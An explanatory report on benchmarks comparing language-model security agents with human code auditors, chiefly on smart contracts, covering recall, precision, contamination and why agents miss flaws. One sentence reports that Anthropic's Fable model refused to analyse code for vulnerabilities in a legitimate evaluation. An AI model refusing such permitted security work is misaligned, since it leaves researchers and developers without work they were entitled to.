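# Why language model red teamers miss vulnerabilities that manual code review finds

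## What is being compared, and how is a miss counted?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program should prevent, such as reading another customer's messages or running commands on a stranger's server. Not every bug is a vulnerability. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation of bug-finding tools by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "bug" for any defect and "vulnerability" for a weakness that someone could trigger, by accident or on purpose, violating the system's security policy. Vulnerabilities that become public usually get a CVE number, an identifier in a shared catalogue.

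In manual code review, people look for vulnerabilities by reading source code. The review is called an audit if a client pays for it and sets its scope. Red teaming consists mainly of attacking a system as a hostile outsider would. Language models now both read code and attack systems. They do this as agents, running tools in a loop inside a scaffold, which is the program that supplies the model's tools, instructions, memory and budget.

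Whether language model agents look better or worse than human reviewers depends a good deal on the list of flaws that researchers score them against. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security company AISLE has more than 280 CVEs credited to its language model analyser, many of them in projects like OpenSSL and curl that people had reviewed for years. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on EVMbench, a list of flaws that human auditors had reported in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money), and the best agent found 47.5% of them. The two results involve different software and models, but they also differ in who first found the flaws on the list, and that alone can decide which side appears to be ahead.

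### Four kinds of tester

A human auditor reads the source code, usually with the documentation at hand, and works out what the program should do and where it might fail to do it. The auditor gets no automatic signal of success, so they argue that some sequence of actions would break a rule, and the developers or contest judges accept or reject the argument. The audit ends when the time runs out. In the contests that supplied EVMbench's list, independent auditors compete to find flaws within a fixed period, so the report records what those auditors found in that time.

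An agent that reads code works from much the same material. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) describes one at Airbnb that can open a file, list a directory, and search for file names that fit a pattern. It gets up to 60 turns, and each file read stops at 50,000 characters. At the end it reports its findings in a standard format, leaving out any in which its confidence is below 0.7. It cannot run the program, so it has only its own reasoning to go on. Some other agents can also execute commands, including Codex and Claude Code, which Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*. A model may stop well before its budget runs out. When Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri gave Opus 4.7 40 code changes that had each introduced a known vulnerability, it opened no further files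 on 12 of them and returned an empty list.

In a penetration test, an agent with permission to attack a running system sends requests and reads the responses. In a white-box test the tester also has the source code, while in a black-box test the tester must reason "only from externally observable behavior" (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026, *From Controlled to the Wild*). Benchmark makers can give the agent a clear signal of success by hiding a secret string, called a flag, where only a successful attacker could read it, or by requiring the agent to run a command on the target. For smart contracts, Peng and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if replaying it left the attacker with a net profit, and they stopped each attempt after six hours. Real systems contain no flags, so the agent has to judge whether an odd response indicates a vulnerability.

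A fuzzer is a program that runs the target on a large number of generated inputs and watches for failures, without needing a description of what the target is for. An oracle is the signal that a flaw has been triggered, and a fuzzer's oracle is usually a crash. A crash is strong evidence of a flaw because correct code should not crash, but the fuzzer has to trigger one first. In a comparison on 20 known flaws in compiled programs, *Veritas* (2026) reports that the fuzzer AFL++ found 10% of them and raised no false alarms. Its random changes to the input rarely produced the right path and memory state in the time allowed. Fuzzing can continue indefinitely, so researchers set a stopping point, and they repeat runs because the results depend partly on chance. The experiments in *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (2020) lasted five hours each, with five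 repetitions.

A crash oracle also fails to detect logic bugs, in which a program breaks an invariant, a rule it should always obey, but keeps running normally. For example, a shop's program might show one customer another customer's invoice without producing any error that the fuzzer could detect. Finding a logic bug requires knowing the rule, which often nobody has written down.

### Recall and precision

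Researchers score testers against a list of known vulnerabilities, the ground truth, using two ratios. Recall is the share of the known vulnerabilities that the tester finds. Precision is the share of the tester's reports that describe real vulnerabilities. With TP for true positives (correct reports), FN for false negatives (known flaws the tester missed) and FP for false positives (reports of flaws that do not exist), the usual formulas are:

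Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Take a program with ten known flaws and an agent that files eight reports. Five of the reports match flaws on the list, one describes a real flaw that is not on the list, and two are false. Recall is 5/10, or 50%. The sixth real flaw does not count towards it, because recall only concerns the list. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, as long as somebody checks the three reports that matched nothing. The scores change if the researchers treat the unlisted flaw differently:

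| What the researchers do with the unlisted flaw | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm it, but leave the list alone | 5/10 (50%) | 6/8 (75%) |
| Count it as a false alarm | 5/10 (50%) | 5/8 (62.5%) |
| Confirm it and add it to the list | 6/11 (55%) | 6/8 (75%) |

Published studies use all of these treatments. Li and colleagues ran Codex and Claude Code on 110 known flaws in C and C++ code. Together the two agents made 131 of 220 possible finds (60% recall) and filed 407 reports (32% precision). Li and colleagues counted a report as false if it touched a vulnerable file but didn't match the known flaw. They concede that some of these reports might be real, but argue that most reports from such tools turn out to be wrong. *LLMSec-AV* (2026), on software for autonomous vehicles, follows a similar rule and calls the resulting precision a lower bound, which seems the right way to read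 all such figures. Simecek and colleagues and the Airbnb researchers avoid the problem by reporting only recall. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), which covers ordinary app defects rather than security, audits a sample of 20 unmatched reports per agent. Conde and colleagues want experts to review unmatched reports periodically and add the real ones to the list of known flaws.

The definition of a match varies just as much. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) counts a report as a match if it names the right file. *LLMSec-AV* requires a location within ten lines of the known flaw. An agent that reports flaws throughout a file will sometimes meet that test by chance, so the study also calculates the recall each tool would get if its line numbers were random. Simecek and colleagues are much stricter and require a report to identify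 the same code path, root cause, attack condition and impact.

Another language model usually decides whether a report matches. Peng and colleagues tested three such judges with doctored reports. Each accepted all 120 reports that still described the right flaw and wrongly accepted one to three of the 120 that did not, so errors by the judge hardly affect the study's scores. In the Airbnb study, however, the judge answered "unknown" seven times for the model Sonnet 4.6 on the 40 code changes, and each of those answers lowered the model's score just as a miss would.

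A case counted as a miss may still include genuine findings, as one of the Airbnb cases shows. The known flaw exposed private messages through one endpoint, an address at which a service accepts requests. Sonnet 4.6 reported eight missing permission checks on five related endpoints in the same service. None was the known flaw, so the case counted as a miss. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri think all eight could be genuine, and they point out that a company scanning its own code would want to hear about them. The score is still correct for anyone relying on the agent to catch the known flaw.

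### Where the list comes from

Benchmark makers take their lists from past bugs, from planted bugs, or from the findings of earlier human audits.

Past bugs are real, and the fix helps to prove it because, as the Airbnb researchers note, a vulnerability must be in the code just before its fix and gone just after. But a list of past bugs contains only what somebody noticed, reported and repaired. Airbnb's came from its own engineers, hired penetration testers and outsiders paid for reports through a bug bounty. Flaws in permission checks were so common that the Airbnb researchers rebalanced the sample, and they attributed the excess to how those channels find bugs. According to *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), lists drawn from OSS-Fuzz, a large public fuzzing service, consist mainly of memory corruption in C and C++, the kind of flaw that makes programs crash, so a fuzzer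 should do well on them. Testing language models on past bugs also risks contamination, because a model may have seen the published answer during training.

HoF-Bench has the opposite bias. Its 95 past bugs are all CVEs that AISLE's own system discovered, in eight projects. The people and fuzzers that had checked this code before missed every one of them, so they would score zero on the list no matter how many other flaws they had caught. Small, cheap language models found up to 65 of the 95 when told which files to examine. This is good evidence that language models can find flaws that human review missed, but it doesn't show how many flaws human review had already removed.

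Researchers can plant as many bugs as they like and know where each one is, but the bugs they get depend on the tool that plants them. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* points out that two well-known sets, LAVA and Rode0day, contain only buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. EvilCoder chooses where to plant bugs using static analysis (searching code by fixed rules, without running it). *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) warns that EvilCoder's bugs inherit the limitations of that analysis and may bias tests of similar tools.

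Planted bugs also tend to be easier to find. The NIST team added 26 bugs to Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic that already contained 49 known real ones. Excluding tools that found nothing, static analysers found on average 29% of the planted bugs and 9% of the real ones. Delaitre and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the planted bugs being less complex. The tools ran in 2018 and 2019 and none was a language model, so the figures cannot be applied to agents, but a high score on planted bugs still deserves some suspicion. A list of planted bugs also leaves out the host program's own flaws, which is why *GUITAR-Bench* audits reports that don't match the list.

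Lists of flaws from human audits come closest to the comparison in this report's title, but they are also the most lopsided. The humans score 100% by construction, so the agent can at best tie, and its extra finds don't count. Suppose the ten known flaws in the example above came from an audit. The humans then have a recall of 10/10 and the agent 5/10, although the agent found a flaw that all the humans missed. Adding that flaw to the list makes little difference, since the scores become 10/11 and 6/11. Twenty extra finds would reverse the result, but a benchmark that only measures recall against the original list would not show this. The 100% also belongs to the auditors as a group, so a single contestant who found three of the ten flaws would have a lower recall than the agent.

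Some researchers correct for part of this. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) manually checked findings that were absent from the contest report and counted the real ones as true positives. This corrects the agent's precision, but the humans' score changes only if those flaws are also added to the list of known flaws.

Audit-based lists are still useful for showing what tools miss, because a flaw that people found and a tool did not is a genuine miss. The pattern of such misses can also be informative. *Evaluating Bug Finders*, a 2015 NIST paper by Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues, describes an early case in which Kupsch and Miller compared static analysers with an in-depth manual assessment. The tools found simple coding mistakes but none of the vulnerabilities that required a deep understanding of the code or its design. The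 comparison could not have shown what the human assessors missed.

### Why nobody knows the true recall

True recall is the share of all the flaws in a program that a tester finds. It can't be measured for any large program in real use because nobody has a full list of the flaws. According to the 2015 NIST paper, a good test needs realistic code, enough flaws for meaningful statistics, and knowledge of where every flaw is, but each kind of test meets only two of these requirements. Production software is realistic and has enough flaws, but nobody knows where they all are. Publicly reported CVEs are known flaws in real code, but any one program has too few of them. Artificial test programs have enough flaws in known places but do not resemble real code. The paper's table of what each kind of test can measure lists recall on production software as "N/A". Li and colleagues accepted the same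 limit in 2026, when they estimated how many of the tools' warnings were false for 24 live open-source projects and modules but gave no recall.

Even when people carefully check small programs, their labels can leave some vulnerabilities uncounted. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), reviewers labelled 1,080 short pieces of model-written code. They checked each piece only for the one type of weakness associated with it, so code labelled "secure" could still contain other types. Against these labels, the static analysers CodeQL and Semgrep had recalls of 0.34 and 0.54. Semgrep still passed almost the same share of samples as secure as the reviewers did, 60% compared with 61%. But it agreed with them on only 65% of individual samples, so its misses and false alarms had roughly cancelled out in the totals.

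Conde and colleagues argue that a list of known flaws in a realistic target should never count as finished. Updating the list makes scores fairer, but can add only flaws that somebody has found. Researchers can at most estimate how many flaws every tester missed, based on how much different testers' findings overlap.

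## How many of the flaws that human auditors report do agents find?

The largest public comparisons between agents and human auditors concern smart contracts. Anyone can usually call a smart contract's functions, so an attacker who finds a flaw can immediately take the contract's money, and nobody can reverse the transfer. Project teams therefore pay for audits before they deploy a contract, and many of the reports are public.

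In February 2026, the best agent found slightly under half of the serious flaws on the best-known list drawn from human auditors' reports. A few months later, a newer model found about two thirds of the flaws on that list, and about 80% when given written audit instructions. Scores on some other lists are lower. When the audit firm Dedaub tested agents on six of its own audits in the autumn, the typical agent found 45% of the serious flaws.

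### EVMbench and its first rerun

The best-known list of such flaws is EVMbench, which OpenAI released in February 2026 with the security company OtterSec and with Paradigm, a crypto investment firm according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports 117 flaws from 40 audits, while researchers who have since rerun the benchmark count 120. Most of the flaws come from contests on the platform Code4rena, and a few from the security review of Tempo, a payments blockchain. All are rated high severity, which here means an attacker could use them to take funds.

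Of EVMbench's three modes, only detect mode resembles an audit. The agent gets the code but no internet access, and writes one report on flaws that could cause a loss of funds. According to Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026), a language model grades the report by comparing it with each listed flaw. It accepts a match only if both descriptions concern the same underlying flaw in the same code path and one fix would repair both. The main score is recall, and OpenAI has no reliable way to tell whether an agent's extra findings are real flaws or false alarms.

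In patch mode the agent edits the code to remove a flaw without breaking what the program is supposed to do. In exploit mode it attacks a copy of the contracts on a private test blockchain, and a program checks whether the funds have moved. These two modes use fewer flaws, 45 for patch and 24 for exploit, according to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score at launch, 45.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex led the other two modes, repairing 41.5% of the flaws and exploiting 72.2% (71.0% on OpenAI's page). OpenAI suggests that agents do best in exploit mode because the goal is explicit and they can keep trying until the funds are gone. Detect mode has no such signal that the work is finished, and OpenAI noticed that agents sometimes stopped after finding a single issue. The 40 audits contain an average of three listed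 flaws each, so an agent that found one flaw in every audit and then stopped would score only 33%.

EVMbench also tested GPT-5.2 with hints. When told which mechanism was broken, the model repaired 90.2% of the flaws in patch mode. In exploit mode, a similar hint raised its score from 62.5% to 76.4%, and more detailed hints raised it to 95.8%. The paper concludes that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck".

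Peng and colleagues reran detect mode in late February and early March 2026 with 26 configurations, each a combination of a model, a scaffold and a setting for how long the model reasons. Opus 4.6 again found the most, 57 of the 120 flaws (47.5%). Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 45 (37.5%), and most configurations built on OpenAI's models found between 22% and 29%. Most configurations ran only once, so small differences between them mean little.

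The 57 flaws were spread unevenly across the 40 code repositories. Opus 4.6 found at least one listed flaw in 30 of them and none in the other 10. If these had been real audits, a quarter of the project teams would have received a report with none of the serious flaws that human auditors found in their code.

The two groups have different commercial interests. OpenAI sells models and is developing a security agent called Aardvark. Zhou co-founded BlockSec, a blockchain security company, and Peng did the work during an internship there. Their conclusion that agents can't replace human judgement suits BlockSec's business, just as high scores suit OpenAI's. But the two groups' best detection scores differ by only two percentage points, so neither group's interest seems to have affected that figure much.

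### Memorised answers and invalid flaws

Contamination is a serious concern for EVMbench because the contest reports are public. Peng and colleagues estimate that about 36 of the 40 repositories come from contests that ended before August 2025. According to OpenZeppelin (2026), an audit firm that is also building AI tools, Opus 4.6's training data runs to May 2025 and GPT-5.2's to August 2025. Both models could have read many of the reports in training. Cutting off internet access stops an agent from looking up a report during the test, but it doesn't remove what the model has already learned.

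Nobody has shown directly that the models remembered the answers, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their own argument doesn't show it either. Even a model that has seen a report can miss the flaws it describes. On three contests from 2024 whose results had long been public, the 26 configurations averaged only 4%.

To test agents on flaws that no model could have seen, Peng and colleagues collected 22 attacks on working contracts that took place after mid-February 2026, when all the tested models were finished. Each attack involved one flaw. Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of its 20 graded attacks (65%), and GPT-5.3-Codex did so in 13 of 22 (59%). The two models would have tied if Opus 4.6 had missed the flaws in both ungraded attacks. The lowest of the eight configurations scored 30%.

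The leading models scored higher on the new incidents than on EVMbench, which is some evidence that memory is not the main reason for their EVMbench scores. One configuration, Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools, dropped from 37.5% to 30.0%. The comparison can't show how much memory contributes, because the two lists differ in too many ways. For example, an incident contains a single flaw that somebody has already exploited for money, while an audit repository may contain several flaws that nobody ever exploited.

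Larger collections of incidents have a similar problem. *CyberChainBench* (2026) covers 541 real attacks and separately scores each model on those that happened after its training cutoff, but models may still benefit from older write-ups of related attacks. The problem may also get worse for EVMbench, since newer models may have seen discussions of the benchmark.

The incidents also weaken the claim that discovery is the main bottleneck, because the agents could often identify a flaw that they couldn't exploit. Five agents tried to carry out a profitable attack in each of the 22 incidents, and all 110 attempts failed. The conditions were stricter than in EVMbench, with a copy of the real blockchain's state and no hints.

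OpenZeppelin also objects that some of the listed flaws aren't flaws. Its researchers checked only audits dated after August 2025, where memorisation was least likely, and judged at least four high-severity entries invalid. In two of the four, the supposed attack depends on a subtraction going below zero, which the contract's version of the programming language blocks automatically. Another entry claims that a signature could be reused on a second blockchain, but the contract already ties each signature to one blockchain. An agent that understood this code would report nothing and lose a point.

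Removing the four bad entries would change Opus 4.6's score in the rerun only slightly, to between 53/116 (45.7%) and 57/116 (49.1%), depending on how many of the four it had reported. But as OpenZeppelin warns, the errors could change the order of agents with close scores. The larger uncertainty is how many errors remain in the entries that OpenZeppelin didn't check. All four bad entries came from Tempo's contracts, not from the Code4rena contests that supplied most of the list, so they are weak evidence of the error rate in the rest.

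OpenAI points out that many widely used contracts have had far more scrutiny than the code in these contests, and that their remaining flaws may be harder to find. This limit would apply even if the list of flaws were perfect.

### Newer models and specialised systems

Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, tested models released in April and May 2026 on the same 120 flaws. GPT-5.5 found 79 (65.8%) and Opus 4.8 found 62 (51.7%). They then repeated the test with 83 "skills" available. A skill is a folder of instructions that an agent can open when it seems relevant, such as a checklist of common flaws or a procedure for an audit. GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits and found 97 flaws. Opus 4.8 found 64 but never opened a skill, so the skills' content can't explain the change from 62.

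Gao and colleagues ran the whole comparison three times, and GPT-5.5's results were similar each time. The model found 79, 79 and 78 flaws without the skills, and 97, 95 and 100 with them. Contamination may still have raised the absolute scores, as the researchers acknowledge, but both conditions used the same model. Without the skills, GPT-5.5 therefore missed many flaws that it was capable of finding.

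| System | Tested by | Listed flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI, Paradigm and OtterSec | 45.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Peng and colleagues | 47.5% |
| AuditAgent | Nethermind | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gao and colleagues | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Gao and colleagues | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.5 with skills | Gao and colleagues | 80.8% |

The number of flaws an agent found doesn't show which ones it missed, but each flaw on the list also has a monetary value based on what the contest paid for it. GPT-5.5 without skills found about two thirds of the flaws and half of the total value. Opus 4.8 found half of the flaws but only 26.4% of the value, so it missed many of the flaws for which the contests had paid the most.

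The agents also made many reports that didn't match anything on the list. GPT-5.5 made 274 reports in its first run without skills, of which 79 matched, and Opus 4.8 made 308, of which 62 matched. So at least 29% of GPT-5.5's reports and 20% of Opus 4.8's were correct, and someone would have to check the rest.

AuditAgent in the table is a commercial system from Nethermind, which sells both the tool and manual audits. In April 2026 Nethermind reported that AuditAgent found 67% of the flaws, against 47% for Opus 4.6. The figure was 74% before a final step that filters out doubtful findings. This step gives auditors a shorter list to read, but it also discarded correct reports of about eight serious flaws. Three of the 40 repositories had also been part of Nethermind's internal benchmark, so its developers may have known them when they built the tool, but that could account for only a small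 part of the 20-point lead. GPT-5.5, released later the same month, came within about a point of AuditAgent without any specialised system around it.

A specialised system can still help a given model find many more flaws. In *Shuttle*, Xue, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested one on 13 projects from contests and confidential audits held in 2026. On average, it found 70.3% of a project's flaws rated medium severity or above, while a simple three-step procedure using the same model found 28.6%. Existing tools found between 8% and 44%, but they ran once with default settings, while the researchers had refined their own system on ten other projects. Several of the researchers work for CertiK, which sells audits.

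### Eight audits from one firm

Dedaub's test is the most recent and, unlike EVMbench, checks what the agents found beyond the auditors' list. In *AI Smart Contract Audit* (November 2026), Mansouri describes giving agents the code from eight audits that the firm had completed before it used AI in its work. Two to four auditors had worked on each audit, for between 4 and 30 working days. Together, they reported 61 serious flaws (rated critical, high or medium). The agents ranged from a leading model given a one-sentence request to systems that look for flaws in parallel and try to prove each one. Dedaub sells audits, so it has a stake in Mansouri's conclusion that AI can't yet do the job alone.

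Human auditors reported 22 serious flaws in the six audits of contracts written in Solidity, the most common language for smart contracts. The median agent found 45% of these flaws, up from 23% in a June run. The best specialised agent found 60%, up from 40%. Mansouri attributes most of the progress to the models. A single short prompt to Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra did better than any specialised system had in June. The most elaborate system scored highest but cost about $756 per 10,000 lines of code, compared with $13 to $22 for a single prompt. Dedaub had rerun it on only four of the six audits.

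The other two audits covered code in less common languages. In the audit of Move code, all the agents together found 9 of 28 serious flaws, up from 3 in June. Mansouri thinks newer models have seen more code of this kind in training. Because this audit has 28 of the 61 flaws, its low score pulls down the total. Together the agents found 73% of the serious flaws in the Solidity audits but 52% across all eight audits.

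Dedaub's staff also reviewed each agent's ten most severe findings per audit. They confirmed 16 serious flaws that the original auditors had missed. Adding those to the list gives a fairer comparison:

| Severity | Flaws on the combined list | Found by auditors | Found by at least one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 8 (100%) | 6 (75%) |
| High | 16 | 14 (88%) | 13 (81%) |
| Medium | 53 | 39 (74%) | 29 (55%) |
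| All serious flaws | 77 | 61 (79%) | 48 (62%) |

By this count the auditors still found more flaws than the agents, but only one more of high severity. The last column combines the flaws found by all the agents, so a team that ran only one would find fewer. But reviewers checked only ten findings per agent in each audit, so they may have missed real flaws further down the agents' reports.

The sample is also small, and each agent ran only once. If Dedaub published any of the reports before the models' training ended, contamination could have raised the agents' scores here too. The test also doesn't measure what auditors achieve with the help of agents, which Dedaub's auditors now use.

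### Agents in live contests

Testing an agent in a contest that is still running avoids contamination, because no report exists yet. The agent also competes on equal terms with human auditors, because its findings can be added to the final list. The agent in *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* placed about 19th among 548 entrants in one contest on the platform Sherlock. As of the paper's date, January 2026, results were pending for two other contests the agent had entered.

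Xue and colleagues entered their system in a contest that ended in November 2026, and it finished third of 896. The organisers confirmed 72 distinct flaws of high or medium severity. The system found 34 of them (47%), including six of the eight high-severity flaws. No other entrant found more than six high-severity flaws, and only one found more than 34 flaws in total.

The system's recall was 47%, close to that of the best single participant but far below the 100% that all the contest's entrants reached together. The comparison with the best participant is the relevant one for a project team choosing between an agent and one auditor. If the alternative is an open contest, the combined result matters more, because other entrants found all 38 serious flaws that the system missed.

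The organisers accepted 78 of the system's 84 submissions, so it wasn't simply sending them large numbers of guesses, though Xue and colleagues had added steps to remove duplicates and verify findings before submitting them. The result is hard to check because the researchers withhold the names of the project and the platform. Some of the other 895 entrants probably used agents too, so the contest didn't compare the system with unaided people.

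### Which flaws agents find and which they miss

In Peng and colleagues' tests, the agents' success depended heavily on the kind of flaw. All 26 configurations found the listed flaws in one repository, and the average score on two others was 88%. These cases involved familiar mistakes, such as a missing permission check or simple reentrancy, where someone can call a function again before its first call has finished. At least seven of the eight agents identified the same six of the 22 later incidents. In each of those six, the flaw was a clear error in arithmetic or in the order of steps within a single function.

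Four incidents were missed by every agent, and another five were each found by only one. These usually involved several contracts interacting, or an assumption about which outside contracts to trust. The hardest EVMbench repositories contained small rounding errors, records that become inconsistent after several steps, and project-specific rules. Auditors had reported four high-severity flaws in the Abracadabra project, but only 4 of the 26 configurations found any of them, and none noticed that a calculation rounded in the wrong direction. Only Opus 4.6 recognised the danger in a function in Coinbase's wallet that removed an owner by their position in a list, although the list could differ between blockchains.

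Dedaub's agents had similar difficulties half a year later. Of the 29 serious flaws that none of them found, 24 were of medium severity. Mansouri says the medium-severity flaws that agents still miss tend to involve business logic, accounting or the project's own specification.

The pattern isn't peculiar to smart contracts. In June 2026 Sinanan-Singh (2026), in *In Security, a Missed Bug Beats a False Alarm Every Time*, reported a test of 21 models on 141 flaws in 41 small web applications. The publisher, Appen, sells data and evaluation services to AI developers. Two experts reviewed each application independently, and a third settled disagreements and looked for anything that both had missed. The list therefore doesn't come from a past audit, although the applications were built as attack exercises and are probably simpler than most real software. Opus 4.8 had the highest recall, 62.4%.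 The averages across all 21 models varied widely by kind of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Passwords or keys written into the code | 87% |
| User input that runs as part of a page template | 81% |
| Insecure storage of sensitive data | 63% |
| User input that runs as a script in a visitor's browser | 55% |
| Disclosure of information that should stay private | 44% |
| Outdated third-party components | 44% |
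| Requests that another website can forge in a user's name | 37% |
| Ways around permission checks | 29% |
| Faults in how the program manages login sessions | 18% |

A model can find a password in the code by reading a single line. To find a way around a permission check, it has to work out who should be allowed to do what, then follow a request through several parts of the program. Sinanan-Singh attributes the low scores at the bottom of the table to the need for this kind of reasoning. Some applications contain revealing names and comments, which may have made their flaws easier to find, but for template flaws the models did about as well on the six cases without explicit clues as they did overall. Appen couldn't score Anthropic's Fable model because it refused to analyse the code for vulnerabilities.

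In The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026), Zhou says that in smart contract audits "AI handles breadth", while people handle depth. This description fits the March 2026 tests fairly well, but it was already too simple by November. One of the high-severity flaws that Xue and colleagues' system found in the live contest arose from repeated interactions between two modules. Finding it meant following changes over several steps, and only 13 of the 896 entrants reported it. Gao and colleagues' best run missed only 20 of the 120 EVMbench flaws, so newer models have probably found some that every agent missed in March.

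The clearest failure in the March tests was on Sequence, a project whose contracts check signatures before carrying out a user's instructions. The auditors had reported two flaws, and none of the 26 configurations found either. One let a chain of signatures bypass a component called the checkpointer, and the other let part of a signature be reused within a session of several calls. According to Peng and colleagues, finding them requires working out how the signature checks behave under different combinations of settings when one call contains another. The contest dates from October 2025, after the training cutoffs that OpenZeppelin gives for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so neither model could have seen a published answer in training.

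Opus 4.6 looked at the relevant code, but its report marked "Checkpointer and Chained Signatures" as secure. For the project team, that would have been worse than an omission, because it gave them a reason not to check the component again.

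## Why do agents miss flaws in code they can read?

When an agent misses a flaw in a short piece of code, the cause seems rarely to be that the model misread the code. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked a DeepSeek model to predict the output of 135 short Python programs and checked the claims in its reasoning. None of its 337 claims about the programs' structure was wrong. Its few errors were about values that arise while a program runs, such as the length of a list. Yet the same model recognised only 45% of 187 vulnerable C and C++ functions as vulnerable. In a smaller sample of these answers, Liu and Gao found that the model had nearly always described the individual lines correctly but had overlooked something or drawn the wrong conclusion.

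Experiments point to three main causes of such misses, and less direct evidence supports a fourth:

- The agent doesn't know the rule that the code breaks.
- The agent finds the flaw, but a later step discards the report as doubtful.
- The agent accepts another tool's false assurance that the code is safe.
- The parts of the flaw lie too far apart in the code for the agent to connect them.

Agents also sometimes stop after finding a single flaw, as OpenAI noticed on EVMbench.

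### Unstated rules

Some rules apply to every program, such as not reading memory after releasing it, while others are specific to one program. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) gives the example of a rule that each voter can vote only once. A model can learn the general rules in training, but it has to infer the specific ones from code that may implement them incorrectly.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) measured how much giving the model the rule helps. The test used 21 logic bugs that developers had since fixed: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in the compression libraries zstd and Brotli. The model received the code from before each fix. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, it could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. The researchers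 ran each method three times per bug and counted the bug as found if, in any run, at least one input produced different results in the old and repaired versions of the program. They scored the inputs only after a run had ended, so the model got no feedback from the scoring while it worked.

In the blind trials the model had only the code. In the informed trials it also had the invariant that the bug broke. Claude Mythos 5 found the following numbers of bugs:

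| Method | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with the model's help | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

*Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) explains that in an informal correctness proof, the model tries to show that the program is correct, and each failure points to a possible bug. Symbolic execution treats a program's inputs as unknowns and works out which values lead down each path. Symbolic execution's score of 13 is misleading because the model found those bugs by reading the source code, and the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two.

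Blind code review missed ten bugs, but the model found at least nine of them once it knew the rule. For those bugs, it could therefore follow the code and construct an input that exposed the problem. A lack of grader feedback can't explain the blind misses, since the informed trials had no feedback either.

However, a rule also shows the model where to look. A rule about how a database rounds numbers, for example, would direct it to the rounding code. In a blind run, the model may have failed to infer the rule, inferred it but not checked every place where it applied, or checked the right place and wrongly concluded that the code was correct. A count of rediscovered bugs can't distinguish between these possibilities. The researchers also assumed that an input that triggered a bug reflected correct reasoning about the rule, but with up to 1,000 inputs, a few could have succeeded by luck.

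Informal proofs gained the most from the hint, which makes sense because a proof needs a statement to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as models make proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes specifying what the code should do. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of work. They describe how Opus 5.5 translated one of Anthropic's own codebases into formal logic and produced 16 sets of bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real but point out that such a run doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct.

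A model that missed a flaw in Anthropic's test may still have found others. According to Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, the models and methods together found 316 other bugs in the old versions of these programs. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the other 127.

Prompting a model to spell out a developer's assumptions can recover some of the unstated rules. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) built a prompt called Creed that takes the model through four questions about a function: what the code does, what the developer assumed when writing it, whether that assumption is reasonable, and under what conditions it would fail.

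One function in the test cancelled a pending payment after checking that the payment belonged to the right website. Creed inferred that the code treated this check as sufficient authorisation, and flagged that assumption as unreasonable because one user of the site could cancel another user's payment.

Liu and Böhme tested Creed on 50 vulnerable functions from 45 projects in ten programming languages. The vulnerabilities became public between September 2025 and March 2026, after training had ended for the model they used, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Creed found 39 of the 50 known flaws. The same model, given extended thinking and a general request to find vulnerabilities, found 34. That difference could be partly chance, but Creed's own score fell to 30 when the researchers removed the step of listing what the code does. Of the 21 flaws that Liu and Böhme judged impossible to express as a general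 pattern, Creed found 15 and the model with extended thinking found 12.

Agents can miss a flaw when the rule it breaks isn't in the code. In one case that Creed missed, a program let users share files that they had no permission to download. General security practice doesn't forbid this, so a reader needs to know the application's own policy to recognise the flaw. A human auditor can look for the policy in the documentation or ask the developers. The researchers gave Creed only the function, which partly explains the miss. They recommend also supplying the application's security policy and trust model.

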